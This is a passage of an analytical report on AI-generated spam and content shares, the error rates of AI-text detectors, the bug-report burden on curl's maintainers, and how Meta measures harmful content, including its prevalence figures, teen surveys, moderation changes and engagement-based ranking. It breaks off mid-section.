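The economist Joshua Gans explained where the cost estimate came from in Digitopoly's *Is SPAM a public policy problem?* (2012). Rao and Reiley assumed that a person takes five seconds to deal with each spam email that gets past the filters. At $25 an hour, that is about 3.5 cents per email, and it adds up to $14 billion a year, which implies roughly 400 billion emails. Businesses spent about another $6.5 billion on anti-spam technology. (The two parts come to slightly more than the published total.)

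Gans thought one second per email was more realistic, which would cut the $14 billion to $2.8 billion and the ratio to below 50. The technology figure was also a rough guess, about equal to the annual revenue of the security company Symantec. But the ratio compares American costs with worldwide revenue, so a ratio for the whole world would be higher. Whatever the exact number, this externality is very large relative to what spammers earn.

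Rao and Reiley also estimated that people would get 100 times as much spam if firms didn't invest in filtering. At five seconds per message, that would cost over $1 trillion a year, though they acknowledged that people would stop using email first.

### What language models change

Bulk spam earns so little per message that using AI to write each email separately can be too expensive. If a spammer earns $100 per sale and makes one sale per 12 million emails, they can spend at most 0.0008 cents on each email. A language model that cost a hundredth of a cent per email would be about twelve times too expensive. It makes more sense to generate a few hundred versions of a message and send each one to many people.

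Barracuda's *Half the spam in your inbox is generated by AI* (2025), a study with Columbia University and the University of Chicago, found that some AI-generated spam consisted of reworded variants of the same email. Spam filters look for words and links that have appeared in messages people reported. Spammers used to get around them with misspellings such as "VIagrA", but a language model can reword the whole message and spell everything correctly.

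The AI-generated emails in Barracuda's data were also more formal than the emails people wrote and had fewer grammatical errors, which helps senders who don't speak the recipient's language well. They were no more urgent, so spammers seem to have improved the writing but kept the same tactics.

Better writing may not matter much by itself. In *A Large-Scale Study of Personalized Phishing using Large Language Models*, researchers sent 7,700 participants emails containing a link. A model personalised some of the emails using information it found by searching for the recipient's email address, and these got almost three times as many clicks as generic ones. The advantage was similar whether a person or a model had written the generic emails, so it probably came from the personal details rather than the quality of the prose.

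Writing personalised emails to everyone used to take too long. *Evaluating Large Language Models' Ability to Automate Spear Phishing* (2026) found that fully automated emails had a success rate of 54%, the same as emails written by human experts. The study estimated that automation could make large campaigns up to 50 times as profitable because it saves so much labour.

Language models do much less to help spammers deliver their messages or collect money. In the botnet experiment, blacklists blocked three-quarters of the emails based on their source, regardless of content. In 2011, Yahoo received 2.5 million sign-ups for new email accounts a day and closed half of those accounts within a week for suspicious behaviour. When Microsoft and others shut down a single botnet, Rustock, that March, email spam fell by a third worldwide. Rao and Reiley favoured targeting the few banks that processed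 payments for spam-advertised goods. These methods work equally well whether people or AI write the spam.

### Automated calls

Speech models could change phone spam more than language models have changed email spam. An old-fashioned robocall plays the same recording to everyone, but a speech model can answer questions and keep a conversation going, which used to require paying a person.

An existing American law covers robocalls that use AI-generated voices. In January 2024, a political consultant arranged robocalls in which a clone of President Biden's voice urged New Hampshire Democrats not to vote in their primary. On 8 February, the Federal Communications Commission, which regulates American phone companies, ruled that AI-generated voices are "artificial" under the Telephone Consumer Protection Act of 1991. Callers therefore generally need the recipient's consent before using them, and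 recipients who didn't consent can sue for at least $500 per call. The Commission later fined the consultant $6 million.

The ruling removed a possible excuse for businesses and campaigns that can be found and sued. It probably did little to stop callers who hide their identity, since they were already breaking the law. It's also hard to know how common these calls are, because recipients often can't recognise a synthetic voice and a phone company can trace a call without learning whether the voice was synthetic.

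### How much of it does AI write?

Better measurements exist for text and music. Barracuda's measurements cover spam email, while *AI Now Writes as Many Online Articles as Humans*, by the marketing agency Graphite, covers newly published articles. *How Much of the Internet Is Written With AI?* (Bestvater, Smith and colleagues, 2026) and *The uneven rise of AI-generated web content* (Visokay, Pan and colleagues, 2026) cover web pages of all ages. The streaming service Deezer counts the AI-generated tracks uploaded to it, and Music In Africa reports the results in *AI-generated music surges on Deezer as synthetic uploads spike sharply*.

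| Material | Sample | Detector and its false positives | AI share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spam email (Barracuda) | Unsolicited and malicious emails, February 2022 to April 2025 | Barracuda's own, calibrated on emails from before ChatGPT; no rate given | 51% in April 2025 |
| New English articles (Graphite) | 55,400 articles dated January 2020 to March 2026 | Pangram, Copyleaks and GPTZero; 1.4% to 1.8% | 50% in early 2026 |
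| English web pages (Bestvater and colleagues) | 490,000 pages, 2021 to 2026 | Open Pangram; about 1% | 10% in July 2026 |
| Web pages in all languages (Visokay and colleagues) | 5.1 million pages, 2019 to 2026 | Open Pangram, plus Binoculars for English; 4.5% for Open Pangram on English-only pages | 24% in August 2026, after correcting for errors |
| Music uploads (Music In Africa) | All tracks delivered to Deezer | Deezer's own; probably no more than about 10%, judging by its first results | 44% in April 2026 |

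The two studies of web pages are hard to reconcile. Both used Open Pangram and drew on Common Crawl, a public archive of the web, yet Visokay and colleagues put the AI share of English-only pages at 32.8%, more than three times the figure from Bestvater and colleagues. Part of the gap exists because only Visokay and colleagues corrected for AI text that the detectors missed. But in their tests, Open Pangram caught about 72.5% of fully AI-generated English text, and adjusting the lower figure for that rate raises it only to about 13%.

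Differences in how the two teams set up the detector probably matter more. It flagged about 1% of the pre-ChatGPT pages that Bestvater and colleagues sampled, but 4.5% of the comparable English-only pages that Visokay and colleagues sampled. Visokay and colleagues also left out pages with fewer than 500 characters of text. For now, a reasonable estimate is that AI wrote or substantially edited between a tenth and a third of English web pages.

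The studies' findings on the trend also seem to conflict, but both can be true. Graphite found that the AI share of new articles had been flat since early 2025, while Visokay and colleagues found that growth in the AI share of all pages had sped up from 4.6 to 8.1 percentage points a year. If half of all new articles are AI-generated every year, the AI share of all articles, old and new, will keep rising towards half.

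None of these percentages measures spam on the web. Websites that few other sites link to accounted for about four-fifths of the increase that Visokay and colleagues found. In their sample, these sites included a Louisville dog-walking service and a German hair salon. A salon that uses a chatbot to tidy up its home page isn't producing spam.

### How false positives distort the figures

A detector that is wrong only a few percent of the time can still give a very misleading count of AI-generated text. Visokay and colleagues set Open Pangram so that it would wrongly flag 1% of the human-written English text in a standard test collection. It flagged 4.5% of real English-only pages from before 2022, which people almost certainly wrote.

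Suppose a researcher runs this detector on 10,000 pages, of which 200 (2%) are AI-generated. It catches 72.5% of those, or 145, but also flags 4.5% of the 9,800 human-written pages, or 441. Three-quarters of the 586 flagged pages are therefore human-written, and the measured AI share is 5.9%, nearly three times the true share.

If the researcher knows both error rates, the correction is simple:

true share = (measured share − false-positive rate) / (detection rate − false-positive rate)

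Here the correction gives (5.9 − 4.5) / (72.5 − 4.5), or about 2%. Using the 1% rate from the test collection instead would give 6.8%, which is further from the truth than the uncorrected 5.9%. Error rates from a detector's own tests can therefore make an estimate less accurate when the real material differs from the test material.

False positives matter less as AI text becomes more common. If 30% of the pages were AI-generated, the same detector would flag only 24.9% of all pages, because the AI pages it missed would outnumber the human pages it wrongly flagged.

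Claims about growth since before ChatGPT are especially unreliable. *Risks & Benefits of LLMs & GenAI for Platform Integrity* (2025) repeats an estimate by Originality.ai, a company that sells AI detection, that AI-generated Google reviews increased by 3,333% between 2019 and 2025. Hardly anyone was writing reviews with AI in 2019, so most of the reviews flagged that year were probably false positives, and comparing a later count with that number doesn't show how much AI-written reviews have grown. The paper also gives no sample size or error rate for the estimate, so the AI share of product reviews remains largely unknown.

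Deezer's figures are more reliable. Its tool flagged about 10% of uploads in January 2025, according to We Rave You's *Deezer says 44% of its daily uploads are now AI-generated* (2026). Even if all of those were false positives and the tool's false-positive rate stayed the same, at least 38% of uploads in April 2026 would have been AI-generated.

### Who does the sorting?

The volunteers who maintain curl, a free data-transfer program that runs on tens of billions of devices, had to sort AI-generated spam by hand. From 2019, the project paid people who found security flaws in the program. This was a good way to get help from strangers until AI let them produce a convincing report in minutes without understanding the code. A developer still had to check whether each reported flaw existed.

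Daniel Stenberg, who created curl, tried several ways to discourage junk reports before ending the project's bug bounty, according to LWN, a news site for Linux developers. He asked people to declare whether they had used AI, but they stopped admitting it after three or four reports. He banned offenders, who could open new accounts the next day. Public shaming worked somewhat better, but not well enough. In *The end of the curl bug-bounty* (daniel.haxx.se, 2026), Stenberg announced that the payments would stop on 31 January to try to reduce what he called "terror reporting".

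In April, however, Stenberg wrote on daniel.haxx.se that junk reports were no longer a problem. Almost every report now involved AI, but most were very good, and 15% to 16% identified a real vulnerability, slightly more than in 2024. Many others found ordinary bugs. Removing the reward may have driven away people who only wanted money, but AI tools were also getting better at finding flaws. Developers on more than 20 other projects told Stenberg they had seen the same change.

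The workload is still growing. Reports were arriving at about twice the 2025 rate and more than four times the rate of earlier years. Curl's developers were checking about six reports for every real vulnerability. Society benefits because people can fix those flaws before criminals use them. But much of the benefit goes to companies that rely on curl, and Stenberg expects the extra work to overload maintainers.

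In February 2023, the science fiction magazine *Clarkesworld*, which pays its authors by the word, temporarily stopped accepting stories after hundreds of machine-written ones arrived within weeks. Charging a fee for each story would make bulk submissions expensive, but it would also exclude writers who can't afford it. Rao and Reiley also had doubts about charging people to send email, because if the money went to recipients, spammers could hijack accounts and use them to send thousands of emails to the spammers' own addresses.

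AI detectors can reduce the amount of reading, but their mistakes hurt individual writers. If a detector has a 1% false-positive rate, a magazine that rejects everything it flags would wrongly reject about ten of every 1,000 human-written stories. In October 2026, the Caine Prize for African Writing put its winning story under review after a journalist reported that a commercial detector had flagged nearly all of it. Visokay and colleagues note that the author denies using AI and that the question is unsettled.

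### Labels, rankings and royalties

Large platforms can sort content automatically, and they don't have to delete everything they flag. Deezer labels albums that contain AI-generated tracks and leaves those tracks out of its algorithmic recommendations and editorial playlists, but people can still search for them and listen. A musician whose work is wrongly flagged therefore loses some of their audience, which is less harmful than having the work removed.

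Deezer also refuses to pay for fraudulent streams, in which bots play a track to collect royalties. AI-generated tracks made up only 1% to 3% of all streams in early 2026, and about 85% of those streams were fraudulent. Across Deezer's whole catalogue, 8% of streams were fraudulent, according to Music In Africa's *Deezer ramps up fight against AI music fraud*.

These percentages also imply that AI-generated tracks accounted for only about a tenth to a third of the fraudulent streams on Deezer. A rule against AI-generated tracks would therefore not address most of the fraud, and it would penalise the few people who make AI music that others enjoy.

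Undetected fake streams take money from other musicians. Michigan Public's *AI music is flooding streaming platforms* (2026) explains that Spotify, Apple Music and several others divide royalties by each artist's share of total streams. If a service pays out $1 million for 100 million streams and 1 million of them are fake, the fraudsters collect $10,000. A musician with 100,000 genuine streams gets $1,000 instead of $1,010, and is unlikely to notice the missing $10 or find out who took it.

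Google and YouTube have rules against spam that don't depend on detecting AI. Since March 2024, Google's search policies have prohibited "scaled content abuse", which means publishing large numbers of pages mainly to manipulate search rankings, whether people or software wrote them. In July 2025, YouTube clarified that creators can't earn money from mass-produced, repetitive videos. These rules allow a hairdresser to use AI to write a home page, but enforcing them requires judging why someone published something, which can be harder than judging how they made it.

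Graphite reports that AI-generated articles mostly do not appear in Google's results or ChatGPT's answers, and suggests this is why their share of new articles stopped growing. If so, demoting spam works partly by making it less profitable to produce. But Graphite sells advice on how to appear in those results, so it has an interest in the subject.

### Sent, delivered and read

AI-generated spam arguably matters little if filters keep nearly all of it out of sight. To judge that, it helps to know how much spam people send, how much reaches inboxes or recommendations, and how much people read or hear.

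Music uploads are clearly rising. Deezer received about 10,000 AI-generated tracks a day in January 2025 and 75,000 in April 2026. Its percentages imply that other uploads rose only from roughly 90,000 a day to 95,000, so AI accounts for nearly all of the growth. For email, we can't tell from Barracuda's 51% AI share whether spammers are sending more, because the share could rise even if the total fell.

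AI-generated music makes up a much smaller share of listening than of uploads. In November 2025, it accounted for about 0.5% of Deezer's streams, and as many as 70% of those were fraudulent, according to Music In Africa's *AI-generated music now makes up a third of daily uploads to Deezer*. Genuine listening to AI music was therefore around 0.15% of all streams. Figures for early 2026 imply a share between 0.15% and 0.45%, so people may be listening to more of it than before.

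The objection is therefore mostly right about music, and perhaps about web articles, since Graphite suspects that AI-generated ones get less traffic. It is less reassuring about email. If AI-written variants reduce the share of spam a filter stops from 99% to 98%, twice as much reaches people's inboxes, even though the filter still sounds very effective.

An email provider should not try to stop every spam message. Suppose that losing a genuine email costs the recipient $10 on average, and reading a spam email costs the 3.5 cents that Rao and Reiley assumed. The provider should then block an email only if it is more than 99.7% likely to be spam, so one that is 99% likely to be spam should go through. A spam folder reduces the harm from wrongly blocking an email and justifies a lower threshold, provided people check it. An email that could trick someone out of their savings needs a much lower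 threshold than an advertisement for cheap pills.

The objection fails for people like Stenberg and the editors of *Clarkesworld*. They have no reliable automatic filter, so a person has to look at nearly everything that arrives, and their work grows whenever writing gets easier. They could protect themselves by dealing only with people they know. Gans suggested something similar for email, a "closed circle" that strangers couldn't write to, and thought it might be worth giving up open email to save the billions spent on keeping it usable. A magazine that shut out strangers would receive very little spam, but it would also stop discovering new writers.

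## What do platforms' moderation figures count, and what do they leave out?

Facebook and Instagram let almost anyone post, so they try to limit abuse by removing content that breaks their rules, and they publish estimates of how much gets through. Their main estimate is prevalence, the share of all content views that were of rule-breaking content. Prevalence is usually far below 1%, but half of all users could still be seeing such content every week. It also leaves out much of what upsets people. Counts of removals and complaints are harder to interpret because they can rise or fall for reasons unrelated to harm.

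### How Meta measures prevalence

Facebook (2019) compared prevalence to air quality, which inspectors measure by sampling the air people breathe. The company, now called Meta, samples views in much the same way. Meta's *Report of Management on the Internal Controls* (2022) sets out the steps:

1. Meta draws a sample of content views. A post with a million views is a million times as likely to be in it as a post with one view.
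2. At least two people check each sampled item against the rules, and a third settles any disagreement.
3. Meta divides the estimated number of violating views by the estimated number of all views.

If 5 of 10,000 sampled views showed bullying, the estimated prevalence of bullying would be 0.05%. That estimate is imprecise, since another sample of the same size could easily contain 2 or 8 such views.

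*Measuring the Prevalence of Policy‑Violating Content with ML‑Assisted Sampling and LLM Labeling* (2026) describes one remedy, which is to check a larger share of the views that software marks as risky and then correct for the oversampling. Suppose software marks 1% of all views as risky, and reviewers check 5,000 of those and 5,000 others. They find violations in 200 of the risky views (4%) and 1 of the others (0.02%). The prevalence is then 0.01 × 4% + 0.99 × 0.02%, or about 0.06%. This estimate is better than one from a simple random sample, but a third of it still comes from the single violation found among the other views.

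Prevalence is a big improvement on the "proactive rate" because it includes views of the posts that Facebook missed. The proactive rate is the share of removed content that Meta found before anyone reported it. For hate speech this was over 97% in 2021, but Facebook (2021) conceded that it "doesn't tell us what we are missing". If a platform has 1,000 hateful posts and removes 40, of which its software found 39 first, the proactive rate is 97.5% even though 960 posts are still up. These proportions are realistic, since Facebook's own researchers estimated that it acted on only 3% to 5% of hate speech, according to leaked documents cited in Engadget's *Meta's latest transparency report details bullying on Facebook and Instagram*.

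The accounting firm Ernst & Young examined Meta's figures for the last quarter of 2021 and agreed that Meta had calculated them as described. It gave no opinion on Meta's rules or on how reviewers had labelled the content.

### Why 0.05% can mean half of all users

For that quarter, Meta estimated that 0.05% to 0.06% of views on Instagram were of bullying and harassment. At the lower rate, a user who sees 200 items a day, or 1,400 a week, would see an average of 0.7 such items a week. If each view is independent of the others, the user's chance of seeing at least one in a week is 1 − 0.9995^1,400, or about 50%.

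Bullying is only one category. Meta published ranges for five on Instagram that quarter, including nudity and hate speech, and together they come to between 0.11% and 0.16% of views. On the same assumptions, 79% to 89% of users would see something from at least one category each week. (The true share may be a little lower, because one post can break two rules.)

Views aren't independent, because a recommender system shows people more of what they have responded to, and bullies tend to return to the same victim. In an extreme case, a tenth of users might get all the violating views, an average of seven a week each. Prevalence would still be 0.05%, but the share of users exposed each week would be 10% instead of 50%. Prevalence alone therefore doesn't show whether the harm is mild and widespread or severe and concentrated in a small group.

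### What Instagram's users said

Asking people about their experiences avoids this problem. Instagram ran such a survey in the summer of 2021, called BEEF after its "Bad Experiences and Encounters Framework". A staff presentation of the results, Instagram (2024), later became a court exhibit.

The survey covered 22 problems and asked each respondent about five of them, chosen at random. For each problem, people could answer that it had happened in the past week, only before then, or never. Instagram planned a sample large enough to detect a difference of one percentage point between ordinary users and a "holdout" group, which had not received its safety teams' recent changes. Detecting that difference for a problem affecting a tenth of users requires about 14,000 answers from each group by the usual statistical standards. Because each person was asked about only five of the 22 problems, the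 survey would have needed more than 100,000 respondents.

51.6% of respondents said that in the past week they had experienced at least one of the five problems Instagram asked them about. This is a poor measure of harm, because the full list of 22 problems included seeing too many ads, app crashes, and too few people seeing one's posts. But respondents would presumably have reported more problems if Instagram had asked them about all 22.

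The answers about particular problems are more informative. The table gives them for users aged 13 to 15. The figure for sexual advances comes from *Written Testimony of Arturo Bejar* (Bejar, 2023), and those for nudity and self-harm come from *Meta Survey Found 19% of Young Teens on Instagram Report Unwanted Nude Images* (Rozen). The other figures are in the court exhibit.

| Experience on Instagram | Share reporting it in the past 7 days |
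|---|---|
| Felt worse about themselves because of others' posts | 27.4% of girls, 14.6% of boys |
| Saw nudity or sexual images they didn't want to see | 19% |
| Received unwanted sexual advances | 13% |
| Were the target of bullying | 8.6% of girls, 14.4% of boys |
| Saw someone harm themselves or threaten to | about 8% |

Among teenagers aged 13 to 15 who had reported some bad experience, 24.4% had received unwanted advances, according to Arturo Bejar's notes to *Internal Instagram and Facebook Documents*. Some accounts wrongly apply that percentage to the whole age group. Bejar had used the number in an email to Mark Zuckerberg in October 2021, while he was a consultant at Instagram. His later correction fits the exhibit, in which 54.1% of the age group had experienced at least one problem. Multiplying the two percentages gives 13.2% of the whole age group.

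### Do Meta's rules miss the harm?

Bejar led Facebook's user safety work from 2009 to 2015, and returned after his daughter and her friends began receiving sexual advances and abuse on Instagram. He argues that Meta's rules cover only a small part of what distresses people, so counting violations will miss most of the problem. For instance, when his 16-year-old daughter posted about cars, someone commented "Get back to the kitchen". The comment upset her badly but was well within the rules. During his earlier job, Facebook's staff found that well over 90% of the issues people reported broke no rule. Half of the experiences that teenagers rated as most intense involved content that looked harmless to outsiders.

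Meta has replied that it acts on both prevalence figures and surveys, which measure different things. Adam Mosseri, the head of Instagram, called self-reported surveys "notoriously problematic" in a 2025 deposition for a lawsuit over harm to teenagers, according to Rozen.

Mosseri has a point that the numbers are inexact. People misremember dates and may answer yes about something that happened a month ago. Instagram's staff knew this, and BEEF took its answer options from TRIPS, an older Meta survey whose designers had added "more than 7 days ago" so that people could report earlier experiences separately. That should reduce the error but not eliminate it. BEEF also didn't define "unwanted sexual advances", so one teenager might have counted a clumsy compliment and another only a demand for nude photographs. The 13% is therefore a bad estimate of how many teenagers were victims of a crime,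 but a better estimate of how many felt they had received an unwelcome advance, which only they could judge.

These errors matter much less when Instagram compares two groups, because both groups misremember in the same way. Users who received the safety teams' changes reported seeing less disturbing violence and having less trouble posting than the holdout group, but more worry about their data. Instagram found no statistically significant difference in the other problems it compared. Meta could use the same method to test whether a safety feature works, even if the exact percentages are unreliable.

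Prevalence is a poor measure of harm in private messages. Of the BEEF respondents who had received unwanted advances in the past week, 68.6% said it had happened in a message or chat, and strangers were responsible 93.8% of the time. Meta's prevalence sample covers the parts of its apps that produce more than 90% of views. Meta doesn't list the parts it leaves out, but private messages are probably among them. Even if they were included, a message that frightens a 14-year-old would count as one view among billions. Mosseri said that most explicit images arrived in private messages, and that many people don't want Meta to read those messages. Their objection is a good reason to use a survey, which doesn't require anyone to read them.

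Bullying is hard to count because a comment that looks like a joke to a reviewer may be the latest in a long series of insults. Meta's *Community Standards Enforcement Report* states that its bullying prevalence figure includes only cases that a reviewer can judge without a deeper understanding of the context.

Still, the prevalence and survey figures for nudity could both be accurate, because one is a share of views and the other a share of people. Nudity made up 0.02% to 0.03% of Instagram views in late 2021, while 19% of young teenagers in the survey saw unwanted nudity in a week. If each user had 1,400 independent views a week, that prevalence would mean 24% to 34% of users saw at least one such image. The survey's 13% figure for unwanted sexual advances cannot be compared with an official one, because none of the 14 policy areas in Meta's report for that quarter was specifically about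 them.

Bejar told Zuckerberg that only 1% of users with bad experiences reported them, and that Meta removed the content in 2% of those cases, a success rate of 0.02%. That figure needs careful interpretation because the bad experiences included crashes and excessive advertising, so most users had no offending post to report. Bejar also asked a better question, how much of the content that people experience as harassment or racism breaks Meta's rules, and wrote that nobody at the company knew.

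### After Meta loosened enforcement

In January 2025, Meta relaxed some of its rules on speech and stopped searching proactively for many less serious violations, leaving users to report them. It argued that its software had been removing too much innocent content. A few months later, Meta said that it had seen no meaningful effect on the prevalence of violating content, according to Social Media Today.

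The clearest change since then has been in violent and graphic content on Facebook. The table combines figures from Engadget's *Facebook sees rise in violent content and harassment after policy changes* and Meta's *Integrity Reports, H1 2026* and *Community Standards Enforcement Report* (both 2026). The explanation for the third quarter of 2025 comes from Meta's *Integrity Reports, Third Quarter 2025*.

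| Quarter | Share of Facebook views | Meta's explanation for the change |
|---|---|---|
| Q4 2024 | 0.06–0.07% | |
| Q1 2025 | 0.09% | More sharing of such content, and efforts to reduce wrongful removals |
| Q3 2025 | 0.19–0.20% | Largely better reviewer training and new review procedures |
| Q4 2025 | 0.15–0.16% | Adjustments to detection software |
| Q2 2026 | 0.20–0.21% | Real-world events |

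The measured share has roughly tripled, so someone who sees 1,400 items a week would now see about three violent or graphic items instead of one. Instagram's share also rose in the first half of 2026, from 0.09–0.10% to 0.14–0.15%. Meta described the increase on both platforms as 0.05%, which is correct in percentage points, but the share grew by about a third on Facebook and a half on Instagram.

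Meta's explanations make it hard to say how much of this resulted from the new policy. Better training for reviewers can raise measured prevalence even if people see exactly the same posts. Meta's *Integrity Reports, Second Quarter 2024* (2024) describes this happening on Facebook in 2024, before the policy changed. If it happened again in the third quarter of 2025, people had already been seeing more graphic violence than Meta reported. The 2026 figures may also reflect a change of method, since Meta announced in March that its next reports would use AI tools to help measure prevalence.

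Other categories moved less. Bullying on Facebook rose from 0.06–0.07% of views at the end of 2024 to 0.07–0.08% in early 2025. It rose again that autumn, and Meta again attributed the increase largely to reviewer training. It had been even higher in late 2021, at 0.11–0.12%. Nudity on Facebook fell from 0.10–0.11% to 0.07–0.08% in the first half of 2026, which Meta credits to language models that found violations its older systems had missed.

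Prevalence also depends on what the rules prohibit. When Meta permits an insult that it used to ban, views of that insult no longer count as violations. Prevalence can then stay level or fall while people see the insult more often.

The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, tried to avoid this problem by applying the same definitions throughout. It analysed nearly eight million Facebook comments aimed at 100 members of the US Congress in the six months before and after the change, according to The Star's *Watchdog* (2026). Violent threats rose from 1,800 to 7,600, hateful comments from 6,900 to more than 30,000, and bullying and harassment from 15,700 to 39,900 (Ynetnews' *Meta reduced content moderation and threats of violence, hate speech jumped fourfold*). A new president took office in the same month, so politics may account for some of the rise, and the total number of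 comments may also have grown. Meta's prevalence figures don't refute the study, because comments aimed at 100 politicians are such a small part of what people see on Facebook that threats against them could quadruple without noticeably changing those figures.

The looser policy had a benefit. By mid-2025, Meta had cut enforcement mistakes in the United States by more than 75%, according to its *Integrity Reports, Second Quarter 2025*. Worldwide, about 91% of its enforcement actions on Facebook and 92% on Instagram were correct in mid-2026. Meta also reports such mistakes as less than 0.1% of all the content people produce, which sounds much better than one enforcement action in eleven or twelve. It published no global figure before late 2025, so outsiders can't check how much the policy improved accuracy in the rest of the world.

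### What Europeans' appeals reveal

The EU's Digital Services Act requires large platforms to report their removals and let users challenge them. In the first half of 2025, Meta removed 14.3 million posts, comments and other items from Instagram in the EU, according to its *Digital Services Act Transparency Report for Instagram* (2025). Software made 86% of these removals, and nearly half of the items were spam. Users complained about 1.49 million removals, and Meta restored 559,000 items, or 37% of the number they complained about.

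The 37% figure is likely to overstate the share of removals that were wrong, because people are more likely to appeal when they think they have a good case. Restored items make up only about 4% of everything removed, but that share is probably too low as an error rate, because some people whose posts are wrongly removed never appeal. Meta's own global checks, which found that 8% to 9% of enforcement actions in 2026 were mistaken, are more useful because they don't depend on who appeals.

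People who want something taken down have much less success. Users asked Meta to reconsider 515,000 decisions to leave Instagram posts up, and Meta removed the content in about 8% of cases. For ads and other commercial content, it removed 803 items after 306,000 complaints, or about one in 380. Many of those complaints may have been unfounded, but others may have been valid, like the scam reports that Meta ignored or wrongly rejected.

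Outside reviewers disagree with the platforms more often. Appeals Centre Europe, an independent body that settles disputes under the Act, overturned 70% of the 1,400 decisions it reviewed in which platforms had left up content reported as hate speech (Euronews (2026)). Someone chose to pursue each of these cases, so the platforms' usual error rate is presumably lower. Still, the reversals show that many mistakes can remain after a company reviews its own decisions.

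Large platforms together reversed 30% of the 165 million decisions that users appealed in the Digital Services Act's first two years, according to the European Commission's *Two years of Digital Services Act allows 50 million content moderation decisions* (2026). Maynard calculated in *DSA Appeals, By the Numbers* that TikTok reversed 46% of appealed decisions in the second half of 2025, while YouTube reversed under 10%. YouTube may make fewer mistakes or be less willing to admit them. It also suspended users 1.5 million times for making "manifestly unfounded complaints", which could discourage people with valid complaints too.

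Some of the data are unreliable. *Disarranged Harmonization of Transparency Reporting by Social Media Platforms* (Trujillo, Tessa and Cresci, 2026) examines the first reports in the EU's new standard format and finds problems at all eight of the largest social platforms. YouTube reported 47 million monthly users in the Netherlands, which has 18 million residents. Using that number to calculate removals per user would give a very misleading result.

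### Why fewer removals may not mean less harm

Even accurate removal counts are as ambiguous for harmful posts as for scam ads. Suppose people post 1,000 harmful items one year and the platform removes 80%, leaving 200. The next year they post 1,500 and the platform removes half. Removals fall from 800 to 750, but the number left up rises from 200 to 750. Removals could also fall because people posted less harmful content, and the two cases would look the same in a report that counted only removals.

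User reports are ambiguous too, as they were for scam ads. Reports of bullying on Facebook in the EU fell by about 30% between the second half of 2025 and the first half of 2026, and reports of hate speech fell by about 19%, according to Social Media Today. Part of the fall may be due to people using Facebook less. The European Commission has also preliminarily found that Facebook and Instagram make reporting illegal content confusing, as Weatherbed wrote for The Verge. If Meta fixed that, reports would probably rise, and readers could mistake the rise for a sign that Facebook had become more dangerous.

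### Differences between languages

The EU reports also show that moderation works much better in some languages than in others, which a global average does not show. The table gives some of Meta's figures for the first half of 2025. The last column is the share of automated actions on Instagram content that Meta later reversed.

| Language | Reviewers for Facebook and Instagram | Automated actions reversed |
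|---|---|---|
| Spanish | 3,045 | 6.1% |
| German | 635 | 7.1% |
| Polish | 135 | 10.7% |
| Dutch | 111 | 21.3% |
| Danish | 23 | 22.1% |
| Estonian | 3 | 16.8% |
| Maltese | 1 | 9.1% |

Meta reversed automated decisions on Danish content more than three times as often as on Spanish content. A shortage of reviewers can't fully explain the difference, since Maltese had only one reviewer and a fairly low reversal rate. A low rate may be misleading, though, because Meta can reverse a mistake only if somebody notices it. Meta has about 4,600 other reviewers for content that needs no translation, such as nudity, but judging threats and insults usually requires knowing the language.

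Reversals also don't measure how many harmful posts the software missed. Software that often misreads innocent Danish posts probably misses many abusive ones too, but checking this would require a prevalence figure for Danish, and Meta's estimate is global and excludes some languages. Suppose a language accounts for 1% of views and has a prevalence of 0.5%, ten times the 0.05% found in the other languages. The global figure would be about 0.055%. Meta usually reports ranges 0.01 percentage points wide, so the difference could easily fall within a single range.

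The number of Meta's moderators for the EU fell from about 7,700 in March 2026 to about 5,900 in its next report, according to Social Media Today, and the company plans to replace more of them with AI. This could help Danish and Estonian users, because a good language model may understand their posts better than Meta's older software did. Fewer reversed moderation decisions would be encouraging, but only a measure of how common abuse is in each language would show whether those users were seeing less of it.

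## Is harm from recommender systems still accepted?

Much of what upsets young people on Instagram breaks no rule, so better moderation would not remove it, but Instagram's recommender system determines whether they see it. In 2026, American courts and state governments stopped accepting the resulting harm as a normal part of social media. Two juries and a judge ordered Meta to pay for harm to young users, and 47 states settled with the company for up to $17.1 billion. The settlement limits how long teenagers can spend on Facebook and Instagram but barely changes how the apps select what to show them.

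### How engagement ranking works

When someone opens a social media app, the recommender system has thousands of posts to choose from and room for only a few. Most large platforms choose by predicted engagement, which means any response the software can record, such as a like, a comment or a long pause over a video. The method has four steps:

1. The system collects candidates, such as recent posts from accounts the user follows and posts that similar users responded to.
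2. For each candidate, it predicts the probability of each kind of response from this user.
3. It multiplies each probability by a weight that the company has chosen for that response, and adds up the results.
4. It shows the posts with the highest totals first, then uses the user's actual responses to improve its predictions.

With p for each probability and w for its weight, the total is:

score = w₁p₁ + w₂p₂ + … + wₙpₙ

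Milli, Carroll and colleagues (2023) report in *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media* that in April 2023 Twitter's system predicted ten kinds of response to a tweet, including replying to it and lingering on it for at least two minutes.

Suppose the system has to choose between showing a 15-year-old girl a friend's holiday photos and a stranger's video about extreme dieting. The weights and probabilities in this example are invented.

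| Response | Weight | Friend's photos | Dieting video |
|---|---|---|---|
| Like | 1 | 20% | 3% |
| Comment | 15 | 2% | 4% |
| Look for at least 30 seconds | 4 | 10% | 45% |
| **Total score** | | **0.90** | **2.43** |

A recommender system can rank a video well above a friend's photos because the user will probably watch the video and might argue about it in the comments. If asked, she would say she'd rather see the photos. Even perfectly accurate predictions can produce this result, because the ranking formula has no term for what she wants or how she will feel afterwards.

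The company could add a prediction of what each user wants to see, based on a survey of some users. Suppose it predicts a 70% chance that the girl would want the photos and a 20% chance that she would want the video. If this prediction has a weight of w, the photos score 0.90 + 0.7w and the video scores 2.43 + 0.2w, so the photos come first only if w is more than about 3.1. With a weight of 2, the company could truthfully announce that its feed considers what users say they want, but the girl would still see the video first.

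Platforms have far fewer survey answers than clicks to learn from, so their predictions of survey answers are less reliable. But the weight given to these predictions is also a business decision. Like the probability threshold at which Meta bans an advertiser, it is chosen by a few employees and affects how much harm reaches users.

### Do people want what the feed shows them?

Mark Zuckerberg told a Los Angeles jury that people who weren't having a good experience would have no reason to keep using the product, according to Michigan Public's *Jury finds Meta and Google negligent in social media harms trial* (2026). If he is right, a feed that holds people's attention must be giving them roughly what they want.

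Milli and colleagues tested this on Twitter in February 2023. For each of 806 American users, they collected the first ten tweets that engagement ranking would have shown and the ten newest tweets from accounts the person followed. The users then answered questions about all the tweets in random order.

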